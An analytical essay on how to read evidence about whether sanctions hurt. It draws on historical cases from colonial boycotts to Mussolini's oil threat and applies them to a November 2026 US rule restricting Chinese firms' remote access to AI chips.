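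Asking in 1999 who supplied the interviewers would have given analysts reason to doubt Unicef's result. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 50% chance that child mortality had doubled, and a 95% chance that a survey would report a real doubling. If she thought an honest survey had a 5% chance of reporting a false doubling, Unicef's result would raise her estimate from 50% to 95%. If she thought a government that supplied the interviewers had a 60% chance of producing a false doubling, her estimate would rise only to 61%. Iraq's figures carried the name of a UN agency, so the government's role was harder to see than in Cuba's yearly tally of embargo losses.

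The Kurdish north offered a second check at the time. It was under the same sanctions, yet the survey's figures showed child mortality there falling back to 68 per 1,000 by 1993 while it kept rising in the areas Saddam controlled. The north had good farmland and open borders, so the contrast didn't prove fraud, but it was a good reason to repeat some of the interviews with independent staff, as Zaidi had done in Baghdad.

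### The merchants' petitions

The Stamp Act of 1765 taxed newspapers, legal documents and other papers in Britain's American colonies. Merchants in New York, Philadelphia and Boston agreed to stop importing British goods from 1 January 1766. In London, merchants who traded with the colonies formed a committee led by Barlow Trecothick, which wrote to some 30 British towns asking them to petition Parliament. About 25 did. The London petition said that the colonists owed British merchants "several millions sterling" and could not pay because of the new taxes and restrictions (Macmillan, *London Merchants Petition to Repeal the Stamp Act, 1766*). A Manchester manufacturer told the House of Commons that he had laid off about 2,400 workers, and a London shoemaker said he had kept 45 of his 300.

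Parliament repealed the Stamp Act in March 1766, and the colonists concluded that their boycott had forced it to. Adam Smith seemed to agree in part, writing in a passage quoted by the Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth that the prospect of a break with the colonies had frightened people in Britain more than the Spanish Armada had. The belief that the boycotts worked is still common. The American Revolution Institute's *New York Merchants Non-importation Agreement* (2026) describes them as a success that put pressure on British merchants and policymakers.

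The colonists tried the same tactic in 1774, after Parliament punished Boston for destroying a cargo of tea. Their Continental Congress stopped imports from Britain from 1 December and planned to stop exports in September 1775. A South Carolina newspaper had claimed that six-sevenths of the English lived by manufacturing and that America bought half of what they made. Estimates of how long Britain could hold out ranged from two or three months to a year.

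The historian Paul Langford examines both campaigns in two chapters of *Before Lexington*, a collection edited by Conser, McCarthy and colleagues (2016). He doubts that the boycott caused the distress of 1765. Trade had begun to slump in the autumn of 1764, more than a year before the boycott took effect, as a wartime boom ended. Exports to Germany and the Netherlands fell too. After Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, exports to New York and Pennsylvania kept falling for the rest of 1766. The merchants had real losses, but they blamed the Stamp Act for a slump that affected most of British trade.

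The government also helped the petitions. The prime minister, Lord Rockingham, had inherited the tax from a rival and wanted to be rid of it. According to a note on his copy of the committee's letter, he and Trecothick had "concerted" it. The book's editors give the colonists more credit than Langford does, saying that the campaign against the tax made it unenforceable and brought about its repeal. Resistance in America did make the tax uncollectable, so the colonists may have been right that they had won, even if they misjudged how much the boycott had contributed.

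The second boycott hurt trade much more and produced fewer complaints. British exports to the thirteen colonies fell from £2.64 million in 1774 to £0.30 million in 1775. London's merchants petitioned in January 1775, warning of "utter ruin" for thousands of workers, as *This Day In History* recounts. But a merchant in the Commons said some of the signers hoped the petition would fail. Glasgow's merchants petitioned too, and reportedly let the prime minister, Lord North, know they had done so only to keep their credit in America. Birmingham sent one petition for leniency and another for enforcing the law.

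The merchants' situation had changed in several ways.

| | 1765–66 | 1774–75 |
|---|---|---|
| British trade | A slump in most markets | Prosperity in most industries |
| Colonists' debts | Colonists said they couldn't pay | A year of exports paid many of them |
| The government | Helped to organise the petitions | Refused concessions, then placed war orders |
| Merchants' opinion of the colonists | Good customers with a grievance | Ungrateful, and a threat to the trade laws |

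The debts mattered most to the merchants, who gave colonists long credit and feared losing the money. Congress let exports continue for nine months after it stopped imports, so large amounts of American tobacco and grain went to Britain while almost nothing went back. Tobacco buyers rushed to stock up before the cut-off, and a very poor English harvest in 1774 had raised demand for grain. British imports from the colonies rose from £1.40 million to £1.95 million. John Hancock, a Boston merchant who was notoriously slow to pay, sent his London suppliers a cargo worth nearly £13,000 and ended up in credit.

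Two Virginian brothers in London foresaw the problem. William Lee warned in September 1774 that only stopping imports and exports together would win the merchants over. In December his brother Arthur predicted that a year's crop would let the merchants "subsist themselves under a suspension of trade" for at least a year. Congress delayed the export ban for practical reasons, above all because southern planters were reluctant to lose a harvest.

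Manufacturers had other customers. British exports to Europe rose from £10.0 million to £10.7 million in 1775, and some goods probably reached the colonies through Canada and the West Indies. These sales didn't make up for the lost market, and blanket makers in Yorkshire went hungry that winter. But after war broke out in April 1775, the government began buying uniforms and weapons, and one Birmingham gunsmith received an order for 600 rifles. Langford thinks the result might have been different if more time had passed between the boycott and the war orders.

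The merchants had also lost patience with the colonists. They had reportedly spent £1,500 campaigning against the Stamp Act, and by 1767 only Rhode Island had formally thanked them. They then received requests for wider changes to the trade laws that kept colonial business in British hands. Merchants could oppose a tax that disturbed their trade and still support the laws that guaranteed it.

Colonists could have checked their theory against their 1768–70 boycott over new duties on tea, glass, paper and other goods. British merchants sent no formal petitions in 1769, and the London merchants drew one up only in February 1770, when the government was already preparing to drop most of the duties. This suggested that something other than lost American sales had moved the merchants to complain in 1766. To predict whether they would complain again, an observer needed to look at their order books,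 their unpaid debts, and whether ministers wanted to hear from them.

### King Cotton

When the American Civil War began in 1861, cotton provided about 12% of Britain's national income, and the southern states grew about 80% of the raw cotton Britain used. Three years earlier, a southern senator had declared that cotton was king and that no power on earth dared to make war on it. According to Civil Discourse's *"Wrap the World In Fire," Part III*, Confederate leaders first expected Britain to recognise their government at once, then expected fear of a shortage to force it to, and later expected recognition to follow Britain's declaration of neutrality.

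The Confederacy deliberately caused the shortage. *British cotton and the American Civil War* (Powell, 2021) reports that American cotton shipments to Britain fell to zero in July 1861. It attributes the stoppage to the Confederacy's own embargo, because the Union navy had only just begun its blockade of southern ports. The embargo was largely informal, and southerners also burned some 2.5 million bales, according to Mississippi History Now's *Cotton and the Civil War*.

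The distress that followed was real. Powell estimates that British mills produced only 36% of the yarn the market needed between 1862 and 1864. By the end of 1862 half a million people in Lancashire, the centre of the industry, were living on relief, according to American Heritage. A Macmillan history textbook puts the number of unemployed workers that year at 2 million. That figure must include workers outside the cotton industry, since the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative counts more than 600,000 people in the industry itself and nearly four million who depended on it in some way.

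Britain never recognised the Confederacy. The same textbook calls southern hopes "not unreasonable" and says Britain leaned towards recognition in 1862. Powell says British politicians discussed recognition but were never likely to grant it. Either way, the Confederates had predicted the economic damage much better than its political effect.

Most accounts say the South's huge cotton exports in the late 1850s and in 1860 had filled British warehouses, so the shortage didn't begin to hurt until 1862. By then the Union was winning battles in the west, and in September its army turned back a Confederate invasion of Maryland. American Heritage adds that Britain feared a Union invasion of Canada.

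Powell accepts that Britain had stocks but denies that there was a glut. The worldwide cotton trade always needed several months' supply in warehouses and on ships. Nobody in Britain expected the war to outlast those stocks, so when prices rose, traders sold what they had. Mills were already working short hours because the war had frightened off buyers, and people who didn't understand the trade took short hours and full warehouses as proof of overproduction. In Powell's view, historians have mostly repeated their mistake. The dispute matters for explaining what caused the famine, but on both accounts the stocks gave British ministers most of a year before they had to face a real shortage.

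Other suppliers helped less than many accounts suggest. The textbook says that manufacturers found new sources in India, Egypt and elsewhere in 1862, but the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative puts Britain's cotton supply for the rest of the war at less than half of what it needed. Powell says the gap was too large to fill at short notice.

The embargo failed as a threat mainly because the people it hurt weren't the people who would decide. By Powell's figures, 16% of the population depended on cotton and the other 84% were doing well. Britain was also selling weapons to the Union and buying its grain and flour, which, according to Macmillan's textbook, encouraged Britain to stay neutral.

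Giving in would also have brought heavy losses. Recognition alone would not have brought back the cotton once the Union blockade was working, and breaking the blockade would probably have meant war. Suppose, for illustration, that Britain lost 12 units from the shortage and would lose 30 from a war, and that fighting had a 60% chance of restoring the supply. Fighting would recover an expected 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 units, much less than the 30 lost. Even if the shortage had taken 40 units, the expected recovery would have been only 24, still less than the loss from war.

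A Confederate planner could have run this check in 1861 without knowing how bad things would get in Lancashire. He needed to know how much cotton was already in Britain, who would lose their income when it ran out, and what the British cabinet would have to risk to get more. He would have found that the restriction would impose heavy costs and greatly reduce capability but had little chance of winning recognition for the Confederacy, which was his goal.

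### The same errors with chips

Iraq's government invented a harm, or at least exaggerated one. The closest equivalent in the chip dispute would be an estimate of China's lost computing power based on data that only Chinese ministries could have collected, even if an international body published it.

The colonists relied on a true signal of distress from 1766 after it no longer held. An analyst would make the same mistake by citing Beijing's 2025 request for high-bandwidth memory as evidence of a shortage in 2027.

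The harm was real, but the Confederates were wrong to think it gave them leverage. Anyone who expected Beijing to welcome Nvidia's H20 because Chinese companies needed chips made the same mistake.

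## Sanctions cases where defiance hid the damage

Saddam Hussein's government wanted the world to see the harm that sanctions did, but other governments have hidden it, hoping that their enemies would drop the sanctions as futile. South Africa under apartheid, white-ruled Rhodesia and fascist Italy all projected confidence, and foreign observers misjudged the pressure on each of them, though not always by underestimating it.

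### South Africa's oil

In 1973 Arab and African states stopped selling oil to South Africa because of apartheid, its system of racial segregation under white rule. South African officials said they had expected the embargo. F. W. de Klerk, then the energy minister, told parliament in 1980 that the country had begun stockpiling oil "long before the words 'energy crisis' became fashionable". The state company Sasol was also making petrol from coal, and opened two more plants, one in 1980 and one in 1982.

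The law kept nearly everything else about oil secret. Mills's *The Mossgas Legacy* lists several acts that stopped oil companies and their staff from saying where South Africa's crude came from. In March 1983 a minister asked parliament to praise the government's efforts to secure oil and, in the same sentence, to stress the need for confidentiality, according to South African Hansard's *House of Assembly* (1983).

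Outsiders mostly believed that South Africa was coping. TIME's *A Golden Bonanza*, written during the Arab embargo, reported that the country had "not just survived the oil squeeze" but was prospering, because higher oil prices had helped push up the price of its gold. The CIA's *South Africa* (1986) was more careful, judging that two decades of preparation had insulated the economy fairly well from many possible sanctions but had considerably reduced its potential growth.

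The optimism of 1973 was reasonable, because Iran under the shah supplied about 95% of South Africa's oil despite the embargo. After the shah fell in 1979, South Africa had to buy through middlemen, often illegally. Mills puts their commission at about 20% and says the premium over the world price was at times as high as 70% in the late 1970s. Citing the Windhoek Advertiser of 25 April 1986, he also reports that P. W. Botha, who led South Africa from 1978 to 1989, said officials had at times told him the country had "enough oil for only a week".

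That remark is hard to reconcile with the stockpile. In the late 1970s South Africa was importing about 400,000 barrels a day and storing 70,000 of them, which left about 330,000 for use. At that rate, it stored a week's supply about every 33 days. Perhaps the scare was brief, or the reports to Botha left out the strategic reserve, or officials drew the reserve down after Iran stopped selling. The reserve later grew much larger. After the government lifted the secrecy law, the Mail & Guardian reported that old mines at Ogies had once held 118 million barrels, about a year's supply. Another article in the paper put the peak of the whole reserve at about 150 million barrels, around 1989.

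Botha also had reasons to tell the story in 1986. Reserves in the 1980s covered six to seven months, so he was no longer revealing a current weakness. His government was considering Mossgas, an expensive plan to make petrol from offshore gas, and approved it the following February. It had also faced questions about how it bought oil. TIME's *Shaken Up* describes a tanker fraud that cost the government $30.5 million, and NZPA-Reuter's *S.A. oil buyers spent too much* reports a 1984 opposition claim that a state agency had paid suppliers 310 million rand more than their contracts required. The story that the country had come within a week of running out of oil would have helped the government justify both the waste and the new plant.

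On the other hand, by saying the embargo had nearly worked, Botha gave campaigners abroad a reason to tighten it, which a leader who only wanted to look strong wouldn't have done. His remark is probably true of some weeks around 1979, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the period.

Later accounts also say Botha claimed that the embargo had cost South Africa an extra 22 billion rand between 1973 and 1984. Mills doesn't give that figure, and it needs checking against the original speech before anyone relies on it. It works out at about 1.8 billion rand a year, and the rand was worth more than a dollar for most of those years. The Shipping Research Bureau, an Amsterdam group that tracked tankers for the anti-apartheid movement, made a similar estimate. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Grip of Oil Embargo on South Africa Loosens*, the Bureau estimated that since 1979 South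 Africa had been paying $2 billion to $2.4 billion on top of an annual oil bill of $1.3 billion to $3.8 billion. The Bureau wanted governments to enforce the embargo, so it too had a motive to choose its numbers selectively, and the agreement is weaker evidence if either side took its figure from the other.

An analyst in the early 1980s couldn't have counted the barrels in the mines, but tanker movements, middlemen's premiums and the claims that opposition politicians made in parliament, where the law protected them, all pointed to a heavy cost. The synthetic fuel plants did too. Sasol's oil cost about $23 a barrel to make in 1990, when crude sold for $18, and fuel from Mossgas was likely to cost even more. Mossgas's planners expected to spend 5.5 billion rand at 1987 prices, and by mid-1990 the government had committed more than 8 billion. Few governments would pay that much for fuel unless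 they feared losing their imports.

The embargo clearly raised South Africa's costs, but it reduced the country's capability much less, since the country found enough oil to keep running.

### Rhodesia's trade

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a British colony with a white minority government under Ian Smith, who declared independence on 11 November 1965 rather than accept a path to majority rule. Britain cut off trade and finance, and in December 1966 the United Nations made sanctions on some goods mandatory. Smith's government stopped publishing details of the country's trading partners, and white Rhodesians took pride in beating the sanctions. The government still shared some economic information. According to *Rhodesia in Mid-1967* (1967), a visitor's account, the finance minister had just presented parliament with an economic survey for 1966.

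The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, expected a quick victory. In January 1966 he told Commonwealth leaders in Lagos that sanctions might end the rebellion in "weeks rather than months". Wilson had a motive for optimism, since African governments were pressing Britain to do more and the prospect of a quick collapse in Rhodesia weakened the case for sending troops. *Three Months Of U.D.I* (2023), an account from early 1966 that is now online, reports that representatives of 24 African states had walked out of the UN General Assembly the previous December as he went to speak, and that in Lagos he again refused to use force.

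Fuel was getting past the oil embargo on Rhodesia within weeks. New Zealand Press Association's *Oil Ban Circumvented* relayed a Sunday Times report from Johannesburg that Rhodesia was receiving over 40,000 gallons of fuel a day from South Africa by late February. The South African government and the oil companies there kept silent about it. The figure alone can't show how well Rhodesia was coping, because that depended on how much fuel it needed, but the report did show that the supply was growing and becoming more organised.

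British exports to Rhodesia fell by 87%, from £13.1 million in the first five months of 1965 to £1.7 million in the same months of 1966, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 04 July 1966 vol 731 cc26-7W* (1966). The fall seemed to support Wilson, but the figures measured only Britain's lost sales and didn't show what Rhodesia was going without. Reports by American chip equipment makers of lost sales in China have the same limitation. A year later, ministers still couldn't tell parliament how much unemployment the sanctions had caused. Jock Bruce-Gardyne, an MP who opposed Wilson's policy, complained that both sides were readier to share good news than bad (Bruce-Gardyne (1967), in *Home truths for Mr Micawber*).

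Wilson's forecast was wrong by more than a decade. The CIA's *The Republic of Rhodesia* (1970) examined why four years of sanctions had failed to bring Smith to terms. White rule lasted until 1979, and Gwande's *'Propping up the rebellion'* (2025) argues that this was partly because large companies helped the economy survive. Hoogvelt and Child (1973) concluded that the blockade, because it was imperfect, had pushed Rhodesia into successfully making goods that it used to import.

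It would be just as wrong to conclude that the sanctions did nothing. The economy did badly in the first few years and then grew quickly until the mid-1970s. Suppose that it would have grown by 7% a year without sanctions, but instead stood still for three years before growing at 7% again. By the end of the third year it would have been 18% smaller than it would have been without sanctions, and the gap would never have closed. Every later report would have shown 7% growth, so Smith's government could have published them all honestly and readers would still have missed the damage.

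By the late 1970s Rhodesia also faced a guerrilla war and much higher oil prices, so nobody can say how much the sanctions contributed to the end of white rule.

The best evidence available at the time came from Rhodesia's trading partners, whose import reports to the UN supplied parts of the record that Rhodesia had withheld. The Spectator's *A mug's game*, from January 1968, discusses a report on this trade by the UN secretary-general, U Thant. In the first two months of 1967, South Africa bought more than half as much Rhodesian asbestos as in the whole of 1965, or more than three times the 1965 rate. Meanwhile, other countries' imports of asbestos from South Africa rose by a third. The obvious suspicion is that some of it was Rhodesian asbestos labelled as South African.

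Even these figures had to be read with care. American importers had ordered 40% of their usual requirement for 1967 before the ban took effect, so some of the trade that followed was legal. The figures also covered only two months, and South Africa may have been stocking up. U Thant wrote only that the trade would need reviewing when more data arrived.

### Mussolini's oil threat

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and the League of Nations imposed sanctions from 18 November. Its members banned arms sales and loans to Italy, refused to buy Italian goods and stopped selling Italy some war materials. The banned materials didn't include oil, coal or steel, and members argued for months over whether to add them.

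Italy's public position on oil was contradictory. In January 1936 the American ambassador in Rome reported that Italy's foreign ministry spokesman had said Italy could meet all its needs with or without oil sanctions (Long (1936), in *The Ambassador in Italy (Long) to the Secretary of State*). The spokesman added that an oil embargo would extend sanctions "from the economic to the military sphere". If Italy could do without the League's oil, it is hard to see why it would go to war over losing it.

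Other threats were blunter. A Milan newspaper article attributed to Benito Mussolini, Italy's dictator, said that an oil embargo would turn into a blockade and that a blockade would mean war. United Press Association's *French View of Appeal* reported in March that Mussolini was believed to have warned the French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, that Italy would leave the League, end its military agreement with France, and stop taking part in the Locarno Treaty, which guaranteed France's border with Germany.

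Some observers took the threats as a sign of fear. *Menace to Peace* (1936), an editorial in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, argued that a country that needed oil badly enough to start a European war over it was in no position to fight one. *Effect of Sanctions*, a November report by the United Press Association, said that military circles in Rome thought an American petrol embargo would end the war in Ethiopia within six to eight weeks.

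The governments that would have had to fight Italy were more cautious. Strang (2024), in *Collective failure*, concludes that the League left oil out of its sanctions partly because an embargo might have provoked an Italian attack. He also gives two reasons that would have applied without any threat. France wanted to keep its informal alliance with Italy, and the United States, which produced two-thirds of the world's oil, wasn't a member of the League. American law prevented the Roosevelt administration from imposing an oil embargo, and American shipments to Italy rose fivefold.

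Despite the threats, the British cabinet decided in late February to support an oil sanction. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, explained the decision to Ireland's high commissioner in London (Dulanty (1936), in *Letter from John W. Dulanty to Joseph P. Walshe*). Britain wanted to recover its standing in America, which it had damaged by backing a peace plan generous to Italy. Italy's recent victories had also weakened the British belief that Italy couldn't win. Eden proposed the sanction on 2 March, but opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked it. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, on 5 May.

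Mussolini's threat was still informative, because he hadn't threatened war over everything. Italy had put up with a boycott of its exports that Strang thinks would have used up its foreign currency in about a year. Singling out oil was therefore something like the comparative statements discussed earlier. But his other threats make this one weaker evidence. In August 1935 he had said that Italy would resist a blockade and the closing of the Suez Canal with all its force (*Italy's Plans*). In May 1936, when Italy had won in Ethiopia and could no longer lose the war for lack of oil, he was still issuing warnings about sanctions (*War with Italy*). An analyst might have put the chance of the oil threat at 80% if an embargo would have crippled Italy and 40% if it wouldn't. On those illustrative numbers, the threat would have raised her estimate of the chance that an embargo would cripple Italy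 from 50% to 67%.

Two years later Mussolini apparently confirmed her suspicion. Paul Schmidt, Hitler's interpreter, wrote in his memoirs that Mussolini told Hitler in 1938 that oil sanctions would have forced Italy out of Ethiopia "within a week". Historians who blame the League for leaving out oil have often relied on this remark.

The claim can't be right as a timetable. The League's committee of experts reported on 12 February 1936 that even a universal oil embargo would take three to three and a half months to become fully effective. It estimated that Italy had stocks of at least 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes in December 1935, while the war in Africa used 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month. Those stocks would have lasted the army roughly two to three years if it had first call on the oil, but only about two months if the whole country had kept consuming as usual.

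Because of this delay, the embargo's start date mattered. An embargo that began in November could have been fully effective by late February or early March, before the decisive battles were over. One that followed Eden's proposal in March would not have been fully effective until June, a month after Addis Ababa fell.

The economic historian Cristiano Ristuccia studied what a League embargo would have done to Italian industry, and he changed his mind about oil. *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, an earlier working paper, covers an embargo on crude oil alone. He estimated how Italy's demand for crude had responded to prices and wages between 1930 and 1935, and used the result to work out how much Italy would have needed under an embargo. He assumed the United States would keep supplying Italy at "peace-time" levels. The table gives three of his results.

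| American crude per month | Italian response | Effect on Italian industry |
|---|---|---|
| 11,415 tonnes, the largest month on record | None | Output falls by 28% from March to June 1936 |
| 11,415 tonnes | Rome doubles the price of crude relative to wages | Output holds, apart from a small dip in May |
| About 2,000 tonnes, the average month | None | Output falls by 80% in March |

This test depends entirely on what "peace-time" means, so in the working paper Ristuccia concluded that an embargo by the League alone would have failed. The model is also rough, since it predicts that Italy would have wanted no crude in June 1936, which can't be true.

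The published article, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), extends the embargo to fuel oil and to the residues that refineries turned into petrol. It reaches the opposite conclusion, that the League could have succeeded if the United States had held its exports of each product at peacetime levels. Figures in the working paper suggest why. In the year to June 1935, the United States never supplied more than 19% of Italy's fuel oil imports in any month, or more than 9% of its residual oil imports. If American exports had stayed at those levels, Italy couldn't have replaced what the League's members and their partners stopped selling.

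According to both versions, a coal embargo would have failed as long as Germany, which wasn't in the League, kept selling to Italy. Italy would have had about 22% less coal than usual from November to June, but it could have met industry's needs by using less for heating and construction.

So Mussolini was probably right that oil was the sanction to fear, though that assumes the United States would have restrained its oil exports, which it never did. His "week" was an exaggeration at best. He may have meant that he would have looked for a way out as soon as the supply was in danger. But he was talking to an ally who despised the League, and the story credited him with frightening its members out of the one sanction that could have beaten him. The source is also an interpreter's memoir published in 1951, not a transcript.

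Italy stopped publishing official statistics in retaliation for the sanctions, so anyone judging its position in 1936 had to do without them. Trading partners' figures filled part of the gap, as they did for Rhodesia. German records show 4.9 million tonnes of coal going to Italy between November 1935 and June 1936, about 4% more than the 4.7 million in the Italian records that Ristuccia later found. The League's experts used trading partners' figures to study oil, and their report was available before Eden made his proposal.

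Italy's coal stocks were better hidden. Ristuccia found the figures in monthly reports that a ministry sent to Mussolini, which showed that the state railways held 2.9 million tonnes at the start of November, more than two months' national demand. The League couldn't see these reports. Officials wrote them for their own leader, so like the Farewell lists they are much harder to dismiss as propaganda.

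### What a missing figure is worth

When a government under sanctions stops publishing figures, its enemies naturally suspect that the figures are bad. The suspicion deserves some weight, but not much, because a government that is evading the sanctions successfully also has something to hide. Suppose an analyst thinks a government is 80% likely to conceal its trade figures if an embargo is hurting it and 60% likely if it is getting round the embargo with ease. Concealment then has a likelihood ratio of 1.3 and moves her estimate that the embargo hurts from 50% to 57%. (These numbers are illustrative.)

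When a sanctioned government stops publishing statistics, the strength of that clue can depend on which figures disappear. Rhodesia hid its trading partners but kept publishing economic totals, which a government would do to protect its suppliers whether its economy was doing well or badly. If a government instead kept its list of suppliers public but stopped reporting factory output, bad results would be a more likely explanation, because the secrecy wouldn't protect any smugglers. A wartime blackout of nearly all statistics, like Italy's, provides almost no evidence of any particular shortage.

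The same caution applies if a Chinese AI company stops saying which chips it trains its models on. It may have too few good chips, or it may have plenty that it isn't supposed to have.

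## A full reading: the US rule on rented chips, November 2026

In November 2026, Washington restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest AI companies, reported earnings that same week, and both talked about their chips. Their remarks are the most useful of several reactions to the rule. An analyst has to weigh these reactions without yet knowing how the rule will turn out.

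### What the rule requires, and when

Reports give several dates for the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) dated its press release Sunday 15 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS filed the rule for public inspection on Monday 16 November. The rule took effect on Thursday 19 November, when it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Existing data centres have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January, and BIS may change the rule afterwards.

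The remote-access part covers customers headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A chip supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give such customers more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. An Nvidia H200 rates about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that are networked to work as a single system count together towards the threshold.

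The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, because the US government thinks smugglers are more likely to divert chips from there. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists two exemptions. American companies in those countries don't need the licence if they file monthly reports, and the remote-access limit doesn't apply to the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

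According to the press release, the rule is meant to stop companies from using rented chips to get around the existing controls. The release doesn't say how much this should slow anyone down.

### The claim to test

The claim is that the rule slows the training of Chinese models over the next year, until November 2027. This is a claim about bite in the capability sense. It needs a minimum delay, because otherwise a delay of one week would make it true. A reasonable minimum is that leading Chinese laboratories finish their next big training runs at least two months later than they would have without the rule.

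The claim is about training because the rule applies only to groups of chips above a threshold. A company can run a finished model on many small groups in separate data centres, each below the threshold. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together, and the rule makes a group that large hard to rent.

The analyst starts at 50%. Earlier controls leaked badly, which is a reason to start lower, but Chinese companies had come to rely on rented chips.

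### The protests

China's Commerce and Foreign Ministries protested on 17 November, as they do against nearly every American restriction. The Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures. On its wording alone, that threat might deserve a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but it looks more like a phrase the ministry now uses regularly than a special reaction to the chip rule. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) reports that the ministry made almost the same threat in August, during a dispute with the American telecoms regulator and the Department of Homeland Security, when it promised "further countermeasures" if the United States insisted on new restrictions.

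The ministry also had a reason to speak up whatever the rule did, because Xi Jinping was about to host Donald Trump in Shenzhen. *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the ministry combined its threat with a call for talks. The ministry would probably have said nearly the same thing if the rule had been harmless, so the protest and threat together get a ratio of 1.1.

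### The missing countermeasures

Beijing doesn't appear to have carried out its threat by early December. On 1 December the Commerce Ministry criticized an American advisory that warned businesses about new Chinese laws. In Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026), a ministry spokesperson complained about American export controls in general but announced no countermeasure.

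When Beijing decided to act in the August dispute, it tightened controls on exports of drone parts to the United States, opened a national security investigation into imported office printers and copiers, and put six American entities on a countermeasure list.

Two and a half weeks of inaction is still weak evidence that the rule is harmless. On 9 November, a week before the rule came out, Beijing extended its trade truce with Washington by two months (AsiaOne, *China extends US trade truce by 2 months*, 2026), and retaliating would have put that truce at risk. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the chip rule to test the truce. Beijing can also say that Washington hasn't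 yet "insisted", since data centres have until February to comply.

An analyst might think this much inaction from Beijing was 85% likely if the rule slows training and 90% likely if it doesn't. The ratio is 0.94, close enough to 1 to leave out. (All the probabilities and ratios in this section are illustrative.) The inaction is stronger evidence about whether Beijing carries out its threats. In August the ministry promised to respond if Washington introduced new restrictions, and Beijing hasn't yet responded to the ones Washington has introduced since.

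### Share prices

Reporters usually link a fall in Chinese technology shares to whatever Washington announced that week. Investors lose money when they are wrong, so a share price is more credible than a statement made at no risk, but it is still easy to misread.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an index of Chinese technology shares in Hong Kong fell by 5% between Friday 13 November and Friday 20 November, with 1 point of the fall on Monday, 2 on Tuesday and 2 over the rest of the week. Hong Kong's exchange had already closed on Monday when BIS filed the rule in Washington, so Monday's fall can't be a reaction to the filing, though it could be a reaction to the press release if that really went out on Sunday. By Wednesday, investors also had Tencent's results to consider. Its profit had risen by only 0.3%, while its spending on equipment and other long-term assets was more than six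 times as high as a year earlier. Alibaba reported on Thursday, the day of the summit.

That leaves Tuesday's fall. If similar shares elsewhere in Asia fell by half a point that day, about 1.5 of the original 5 points might be due to the rule. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) shows that the press was already writing about a possible Commerce rule the week before. Part of the effect may therefore have come before the 16th, and Tuesday's fall could understate it.

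Even a clean figure would measure expected profits, and Tencent earns most of its money from games, advertising and payments. Investors might also have sold because they feared Chinese retaliation. Comparing AI companies with Chinese chipmakers would help, because the chipmakers' shares should rise if investors expect them to gain customers from the rule. A fall in both would look more like general pessimism.

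If a fall like Tuesday's was 60% likely when the rule slows training and 30% likely when it doesn't, its ratio is 2.

### Tencent's call

On Tencent's earnings call on Wednesday 18 November, managers distinguished inference (running a finished model) from training a new one, Ganglani (2026) reports in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said of the rule, "We actually don't see an impact", because Tencent's cloud business mainly runs inference. He said a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips could do this work.

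Martin Lau, Tencent's president, agreed that Chinese suppliers should be able to cover inference. But he called the restrictions "unfortunate" and warned that its next Hunyuan model would take longer to train as a result. He said the setback applied to "everyone" in China.

This statement is comparative because Tencent's managers said the rule would hurt training but not the cloud. They could have said that everything was fine, which would have pleased investors, or that everything was harder, which would have lowered expectations. If the rule hadn't mattered for training, Lau could have given the same reassurance about training that Mitchell gave about the cloud.

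Lau did have something to gain from blaming Washington. If Hunyuan was already behind schedule, the rule gave him an excuse that Chinese investors would accept, much as export controls gave the chipmaker SMIC an explanation for its late plant. His claim that the rule set back "everyone" also suggests Tencent isn't losing ground to its Chinese rivals. Lau knows Tencent's chip supply much better than theirs, so what he said about them deserves less weight.

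Lau also predicted that the controls would "speed up" China's own chip industry. That prediction would please Beijing, which wants companies to buy Chinese chips, and might persuade Washington that the controls are futile. It concerns later years, so it doesn't contradict what he said about the next model.

Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) on long-term assets in the third quarter. Some of that presumably went to chips, so investors could reasonably ask why the next model would be late. Perhaps the money bought chips that are good for inference but not for training, or equipment that won't be ready for months. Either way, Lau was admitting that this spending hadn't protected Tencent from the rule, which makes his remark more credible.

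### Alibaba's call

Thursday's statement by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was harder to interpret. He said the rule "will affect next year's products and services" and suggested that growth in cloud revenue could slow to between 30% and 45%, before recovering to 50% or more by 2028. Cloud and AI revenue had just grown by 53%, to 61.0 billion yuan for the quarter. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 93 billion yuan in the same quarter a year later. At the slower rates it would reach 79 to 88 billion, which is roughly 5 to 14 billion yuan ($0.7 to $2.1 billion) less.

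A company that expected no effect would have had little reason to give this warning. But managers like to set forecasts they can beat, and 53% growth is hard to sustain with or without export controls.

Wu's warning also concerns cloud revenue, which comes largely from customers' use of computing power, while the claim is about training. When asked about Alibaba's own Qwen models, he said it was "too early" to know. His warning is therefore better evidence of costs than of slower training. It also conflicts somewhat with Mitchell's view that the cloud would be fine, perhaps because Alibaba sells much more computing power to outside customers.

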